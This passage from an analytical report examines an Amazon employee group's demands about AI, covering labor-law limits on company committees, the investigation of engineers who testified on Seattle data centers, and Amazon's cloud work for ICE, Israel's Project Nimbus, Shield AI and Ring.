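A bigger gap in the demand is that the groups would have a say only over layoffs "related" to AI, and somebody has to decide which layoffs count. If Amazon had decided, a working group would have had no say over any of the 30,000 cuts, because Jassy said AI did not drive them. A better rule would cover every large layoff, or require the company to show that AI played no part.

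The precedents that AECJ cites are more modest in scope but easier to enforce. Besides their oversight committee, the hospital nurses won assurances that AI would not replace them. The Writers Guild of America, the screenwriters' union, won its AI terms in 2023 after a strike of almost five months. Under that contract, a studio can't make a writer use AI or credit AI as a writer, and it must disclose any AI-generated material it gives a writer. The union did not gain control over whether studios use AI at all. A writer whose studio breaks the terms can take the dispute to arbitration. An Amazon working group would have no comparable recourse unless the company signed a binding agreement.

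### The trouble with company committees

US law also limits the kind of employee group Amazon could set up. Section 8(a)(2) of the National Labor Relations Act forbids an employer to dominate a "labor organization", interfere with its formation or running, or support it with money. Congress passed the rule in 1935 to stop companies from creating unions they controlled to keep out independent ones. The Act's definition of a labor organization is very broad. A committee counts if employees take part in it and it exists even partly to deal with the employer about pay, hours or working conditions, even if it has no dues, officers or contract.

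The leading case is *Electromation* (1992). An Indiana manufacturer set up committees of workers and managers to discuss matters such as absenteeism and pay. The National Labor Relations Board ruled that these committees were labor organizations and that the company had dominated them. Layoffs, hiring freezes and workloads would almost certainly count as working conditions too. If Amazon created the AI groups, chose their members and then accepted or rejected their proposals, it would be doing much what the company in *Electromation* did. In such cases, the board usually orders the employer to disband the committee.

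A stronger group might be safer under this rule than a weak one. In *Crown Cork & Seal* (2001), the board allowed employee committees that made decisions, because they were using authority that management had given them rather than "dealing with" management. Amazon could copy that design, but employees who set company policy risk counting as managers, whom the Act does not protect. In 1980, the Supreme Court ruled that professors at Yeshiva University were managers because they effectively ran its academic affairs. Members of a group with full ownership over AI and layoffs could therefore lose their legal right to organise.

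The law allows other ways to give employees a say. Amazon could set up a group to deal only with the environmental effects of AI, which are further from working conditions, but this would leave out the part of the demand about jobs. Employees could also form their own body, without company money or control, and ask Amazon to meet it. Amazon says its employees have a fundamental right to form or join organisations, including unions and "solidarity and support groups". Or a majority of staff in some part of the company could choose a union, which Amazon would then have to bargain with. Section 8(a)(2) is a good reason to design the working groups carefully, but it doesn't justify giving employees no say.

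Amazon has not announced anything like the proposed working groups. It offers training and surveys employees about the AI tools. The surveys let managers learn what staff think without giving staff a say in decisions. In its November 2026 campaign update, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice did not list working groups among its gains. It said several members of Congress had contacted it about employees' experiences at work, and it invited colleagues to an event on influencing AI policy.

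### The Seattle testimony

Some AECJ members had already taken their case to local government. In spring 2026, Seattle was considering limits on data centers after companies proposed five large ones around the city. None of the proposals came from Amazon, which had no data center in Seattle and no plans for one.

On 3 June three Amazon software engineers, Patrick Schloesser, Darius Irani and Liesl Wigand, testified to city council committees in favour of regulation. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Big Tech is desperate'*, quotes Schloesser contrasting the $200 billion Amazon was spending with its layoffs. Schloesser proposed taxing companies that build data centers each time they carry out a large layoff, and using the money to fund city jobs. Wigand argued that local governments should set the terms for construction, and Irani suggested requirements for renewable energy and better cooling. In Amazon's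 first public response, spokesperson Margaret Callahan told Rogelberg, "We respect our colleagues' right to voice their opinions."

On 9 June, after more than 50 people testified, the council voted unanimously for a one-year moratorium on new large data centers. The next day, an employee relations officer at Amazon called the three engineers into separate online meetings and told them they were under investigation. Dave reports in *3 Amazon Workers Say They’re Under Investigation for Speaking Out* that Amazon directed them to a form for employees who want to speak in public. The engineers did not think the form applied to personal comments.

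Accounts differ on whether Amazon threatened the three engineers' jobs. Canadian HR Reporter's *Amazon workers facing possible discipline after supporting data centre limits* reports that the company told all three they could be dismissed, while Carrier Management reports that it warned all three of discipline and mentioned dismissal to one. Amazon told GeekWire that it had threatened nobody and that dismissal came up only in answer to a direct question. Both sides therefore agree that somebody at Amazon discussed dismissal with at least one engineer. An employee who hears that answer from an investigator could reasonably feel threatened, even if the employee raised the subject.

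On 18 June the engineers took a complaint to the Seattle Office for Civil Rights. Most US employers can legally punish staff for their politics, but Seattle's Fair Employment Practices Ordinance forbids discrimination over political ideology. The city defines this to include beliefs about how government should act, and related conduct that doesn't interfere with a person's work. Testimony for a new law seems to fall well within that definition. The office investigates whether there is reasonable cause to support a complaint, and remedies can include damages, back pay and reinstatement.

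Amazon says it was investigating how the engineers had presented themselves, not their opinions. Callahan said they might have been speaking "in their capacity as Amazonians and not as private citizens", that Amazon applies its policy to everyone, and that it does not tolerate retaliation. Dave reports that two other Amazon employees spoke at later council meetings and had not heard of any investigation into themselves. This supports Callahan's account, because Amazon would probably have investigated them too if it were punishing everyone with that opinion.

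The engineers' lawyers weakened their case by claiming that the three "made no mention of their employer". Schloesser told the committee that "the leaders at my company have laid off 30,000 corporate employees", and the engineers introduced themselves as members of a group with Amazon in its name. But mentioning an employer is different from speaking for it, and nobody listening to Schloesser criticise Amazon's leaders was likely to think they had sent him. On the public evidence the engineers have the better argument, though the city would also have to find that Amazon investigated because of their politics and not because of an honest mistake about the speaking policy.

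By early December 2026 no outcome was public, either of Amazon's investigation or of the complaint to the city.

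## AI for surveillance, war and deportation

Finally, the signers say that AI makes a government far better at watching, deporting and fighting people, and that only a handful of companies can supply it on a large scale. Those companies also lobby against rules on AI, and some of their owners control newspapers or social networks. The signers argue that if the companies and the government help each other, ordinary people will lose their protection against both.

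The matching demand names only surveillance in Gaza, drone warfare and mass deportation. Amazon did not address any of them in its statements to the Guardian and to Paoli.

### Federal credits and state AI laws

The signers say Amazon offered the Trump administration "a 1 billion dollar coupon", which is a fair description. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, which negotiates purchases for federal agencies, announced that AWS would give civilian agencies up to $1 billion in credits through 2028. GSA (2025) linked the deal to President Trump's AI Action Plan. But discounts are also an ordinary way to win customers, since an agency that has moved its systems to AWS will probably stay when the credits run out. The deal shows that Amazon wants government business, but it doesn't show that Amazon supports what the government uses AWS for.

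The signers also say that Amazon lobbied for a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Seek 10-Year Freeze on State AI Rules* cites a June 2025 Financial Times report that lobbyists for Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta were pressing the Senate for the ban, which the House had already passed as part of a budget bill. The ban would have stopped states from enforcing many AI laws, including those against deepfakes and algorithmic discrimination, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*. Chip Pickering, head of the trade association Incompas, lobbied on behalf of members including Amazon. He told the Financial Times that the US needed to avoid conflicting state rules and stay ahead of China, AppleInsider reported.

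Amazon was more careful in a policy submission under its own name, where it complained of a "growing patchwork" of rules but did not explicitly ask Congress to override the states, according to Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade*. The signers' claim is accurate if lobbying through a trade association counts, as it should. But they left out that on 1 July 2025, almost five months before the letter, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban from the bill. Lobbying did not get the companies the law they wanted, but in December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

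### Hosting for ICE and Palantir

Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) arrests and deports people inside the US. It is part of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as is Customs and Border Protection (CBP). The signers quote the ICE director's wish to run deportation "like Prime, but with human beings". The comparison gives no information about Amazon's role, which is better judged from government contracts.

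For *All the Ways Big Tech Fuels ICE and CBP*, Haskins examined federal contracting records from 2023 to early 2026. ICE had spent at least $51 million on Amazon products and CBP at least $158 million, usually through resellers. A 2023 government slide presentation shows that AWS runs "ICE Cloud", which hosts the agency's data warehouse and a hub for searching records of arrests, detentions and removals. It also shows that AWS hosts the Investigative Case Management system, a central ICE tool built by the data analysis company Palantir.

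The records therefore support the claim that deportations depend on Amazon's computing. It is less clear whether Amazon helps ICE choose whom to deport. Palantir has built newer tools for that, including ImmigrationOS and the app ELITE, which uses AI to find people's addresses. Haskins does not report that either runs on AWS. The main users of the older case system are ICE's criminal investigators. Most of what ICE is known to buy from Amazon is ordinary cloud computing, so a ban on "AI" for deportation, read literally, would still allow much of it.

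Amazon employees raised the same objection in 2018, when they asked Bezos to stop serving companies such as Palantir that work with ICE (Fortune, 2018). Amazon has since expanded its work with DHS, which includes ICE. In June 2026 DHS awarded AWS a cloud contract worth nearly $2.6 billion, according to FedScoop's *AWS secures $2.6B DHS-wide cloud project*. It is the department's first cloud contract to cover all its agencies, and DHS plans similar ones with Oracle, Google and Microsoft. The contract runs for a year, with options for four more, and the $2.6 billion is a ceiling that DHS may never reach. Spending the full amount over five years would average about $500 million a year. The ICE and CBP purchases that Haskins found averaged about $70 million a year, less than a thousandth of AWS's sales.

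### Project Nimbus and Gaza

Amazon and Google have sold cloud and AI services to the Israeli government since 2021 under a $1.2 billion contract called Project Nimbus. Amazon acknowledges the contract in a fact sheet, which says AWS agreed to reinvest 20% of the contract's value with local suppliers (AWS, 2026). The fact sheet says little about the customers, but The Intercept's *Israeli Weapons Firms Required to Buy Cloud Services From Google and Amazon* (2024) reports that they include Israel's defense ministry and armed forces.

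The claim about surveillance in Gaza rests mainly on an August 2024 investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which appears in Responsible Statecraft's *IDF using Amazon cloud to store intel on 'everyone' in Gaza*. Unnamed Israeli security sources said military intelligence kept one of its surveillance systems on AWS, with data on almost "everyone" in Gaza. Three people who took part in attacks said the army sometimes used the system for extra information before airstrikes, some of which killed many civilians. Defense sources said the operational use of the intelligence on AWS was "negligible" compared with that of the intelligence the army kept on its own servers.

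The army replied that it had not moved classified information or attack systems from its internal cloud to public ones. But the commander of its computing unit, Colonel Racheli Dembinsky, had said in a recorded talk that cloud companies gave the army "very significant operational effectiveness" in Gaza. Her slides showed the AWS logo, though she did not say which services it had bought. The sources' account is detailed and fits her remarks, so it is probably right, but no public document confirms it.

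The demand is limited to surveillance in Gaza and leaves out Amazon's sales to Israeli weapons makers, for which the evidence is stronger. The Intercept's *As Israel Bombed Gaza, Amazon Did Business With Its Bomb-Makers* (2025) draws on internal Amazon documents showing sales in 2024 and 2025 to Rafael and Israel Aerospace Industries, both state-owned. Rafael gained access to AI models from Amazon and Anthropic, but the documents do not show how it used them. Israel's defense ministry also bought Rekognition, Amazon's face recognition tool, including for a project by the army's Central Command, which covers the West Bank rather than Gaza.

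### Shield AI

The signers wrote that Amazon had announced a collaboration with "an autonomous weapons software company", which they did not name. It is almost certainly Shield AI, an American company that makes drones and Hivemind, software that flies aircraft without a pilot.

In June 2025, the two companies announced a system for updating the software on whole fleets of drones. A developer tests a new version in simulation and stores it on AWS. An AWS messaging service then alerts the aircraft, which download the update. AWS suggests that farms, mines and warehouses could use the same system, but Shield AI (2025) says current deployments focus on defense. The signers' description is accurate, since Cushman, in *RTX teams with Shield AI to bring autonomy capabilities to weapons, sensors*, reports that the weapons maker RTX is adding Hivemind to its products, including loitering munitions,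 which circle an area until they find a target.

Shield AI's drones also help Ukraine. The company told Fortune (2025) that the drones had identified more than 200 Russian targets there that year. The letter's demand makes no exception for a country defending itself against invasion, though some people who oppose surveillance in Gaza would surely want that exception.

AWS said in its announcement that the project was moving from proof of concept to production, and Amazon has not announced an end to it. Amazon's other military work has grown. In January 2026 the US Air Force gave AWS a $581 million cloud contract without competitive bidding, according to EnvZone's *Amazon Web Services Secures $581.3M Air Force Cloud One Program Contract* (2026).

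### The reversal at Ring

In January 2024, Ring, Amazon's doorbell camera company, dropped an earlier tool that police used to request video (Consumer Reports, *Ring Ends Controversial 'Request for Assistance' Tool Used by the Police*). Ring brought requests back after its founder, Jamie Siminoff, returned in 2025 aiming to make it a crime-prevention company again, according to Tom's Guide's *Ring backtracks, lets cops once again request video from your doorbell*.

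Under the new system, Community Requests, police post the place and time of an incident, and nearby camera owners receive a notification. Ring (2025) says that owners can share video or ignore the request, and that police cannot see who ignored it. Shared video goes to an evidence system run by Axon, a police technology company. This is milder than the signers' phrase "surveillance state" suggests, although people filmed on the street cannot choose whether the video is shared.

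In October 2025 Ring announced a second route for police requests, through Flock Safety, whose cameras read number plates. It cancelled the plan on 12 February 2026. Ring (2026) said the work would take "significantly more time and resources than anticipated". Flock Safety's *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026) attributed the decision to conversations with customers, public officials and communities. A few days before the cancellation, a Ring advertisement during the Super Bowl had caused an outcry because it showed a network of cameras searching for a lost dog. Fortune (2026) noted that this feature was unrelated to Flock, and Ring did not mention the advertisement. Given the timing, the outcry probably still played a part.

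AECJ's own influence on the cancellation is harder to see, and a local protest probably mattered less than an angry national television audience. On 13 February, AECJ joined other groups in a rally of 200 to 250 people outside Amazon's headquarters. The rally was planned before the cancellation, and ending the Flock deal had been one of its three demands. Truthout's *Protesters Demand Amazon Cut Ties With ICE and Palantir* quotes Eliza Pan, an AECJ co-founder, calling the cancellation "a big victory for every single person here" and saying that Amazon had known about the rally.

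Ring made a larger change in August 2026, when it announced a new form of encryption for stored video. Amazon said the rollout would begin in September and eventually cover all customers by default. Gizmodo reported that Ring will delete its copy of the keys after 24 hours, which limits what it can hand to police. Fight for the Future's *Ring = ICE*, a campaign page that urges people to switch their cameras off, calls this "absolutely a victory" but objects to Ring's face recognition and its partnership with Axon. Community Requests, the tool the signers complained about, can continue because camera owners share the video themselves.

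### How far a cloud provider is responsible

Amazon's acceptable use policy forbids customers from using its cloud to violate people's legal rights or cause serious harm. Its responsible AI policy also prohibits unlawful tracking and the use of AI to perform a lethal function in a weapon without human authorization or control. These rules still permit much of what the signers want to stop, including lawful surveillance and armed drones under human control.

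The case for selling to governments is that voters and courts should decide how a government uses lawful tools. Bezos argued in 2018 that the US would be in trouble if big technology companies refused to work with the Defense Department. The signers' fear of corporate power strengthens the case for selling, because a cloud company that decided which public agencies could function would be very powerful. The signers respond that the government is becoming authoritarian, so the usual checks on it can't be relied on. Many of the people affected also have no vote, since Palestinians in Gaza do not elect Israel's government and most people facing deportation cannot vote in US elections.

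If the customer can buy elsewhere, refusing to sell gives a company less power than a veto would, but it also achieves less. In September 2025 Microsoft cut off some of the services it provided to the Israeli military, after journalists revealed that the military was storing Palestinians' intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Intelligence sources told the Guardian that Israel planned to move the data to Amazon, according to a +972 investigation republished by The Wire. If the sources are right, Amazon can hardly excuse doing such work by saying that another company would do it, since Amazon was the company Israel planned to turn to after Microsoft.

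Amazon told the same reporters that it doesn't "have visibility into" customers' workloads. That policy is reasonable for general storage, since hospitals and banks would not want Amazon reading their files. But Amazon can learn who a customer is and what it does without opening any files. EFF, a digital rights group, argues that cloud companies should check for human rights risks before harm occurs because their visibility is limited. Ioannis Kalpouzos, a legal scholar, told The Intercept that Amazon's possible liability for work with Israeli weapons makers depends on whether international crimes were a foreseeable result.

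The leaked terms of Project Nimbus further weaken Amazon's defence. According to documents described in The Wire, Amazon and Google may not restrict Israel's use of their services, even when that use breaks the companies' rules. Israel may use any service as long as it does not break Israeli law, infringe copyright or resell the technology. Amazon has not confirmed these terms, but if they are accurate, it agreed in advance not to act on misuse, which a lack of visibility can't explain.

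Amazon's responsibility should depend on how much it knows and how much it shapes the result. It is fully responsible for Ring's features because it designs them. It is almost as responsible for its work with Shield AI, because the two companies adapted the service to a purpose they both understood. For general hosting, Amazon can't inspect everything its customers do, but it can check high-risk customers and keep the right to cut them off. Such checks are more reasonable to expect under the new DHS contract, because AWS is dealing directly with the department rather than through a reseller.

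The demand does not draw these distinctions, and its wording leaves several cases open:

| Amazon's work | Type of service | Would the demand forbid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting for ICE and Palantir | General cloud, partly in a version for government | Probably, though criminal investigators use the same systems |
| DHS-wide contract | General cloud | Unclear, since DHS also handles disaster relief and runs the Coast Guard |
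| Project Nimbus | General cloud and AI | Yes for surveillance of civilians in Gaza, unclear for weapons makers and civilian ministries |
| Shield AI | Joint engineering | Yes |
| Air Force contract | General cloud | Only if "violence" covers all military work |
| Ring's Community Requests | Amazon's own product | Only if "surveillance" covers video that owners choose to share |

AECJ has since made more specific demands in *Amazon leadership*, a 2026 petition with Amazon Teamsters, who represent warehouse workers and drivers. The petition calls on Amazon to drop AWS's contracts with ICE and CBP, keep both agencies out of its buildings unless they have a judicial warrant, prevent its warehouses from becoming detention centers, and support workers whose immigration status changes. It also describes the killing of an Amazon worker by an ICE agent in Texas and the detention of two delivery drivers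 in Detroit.

A manager could check whether Amazon had met each of these demands. But the petition leaves out the February rally's demand that Amazon stop hosting Palantir, and its proposed ban on contracts "with ICE and CBP" might not cover a contract with their parent department, the Department of Homeland Security. In its November 2026 update, Amazon Employees for Climate Justice was still collecting signatures and reported no concession from Amazon on ICE.
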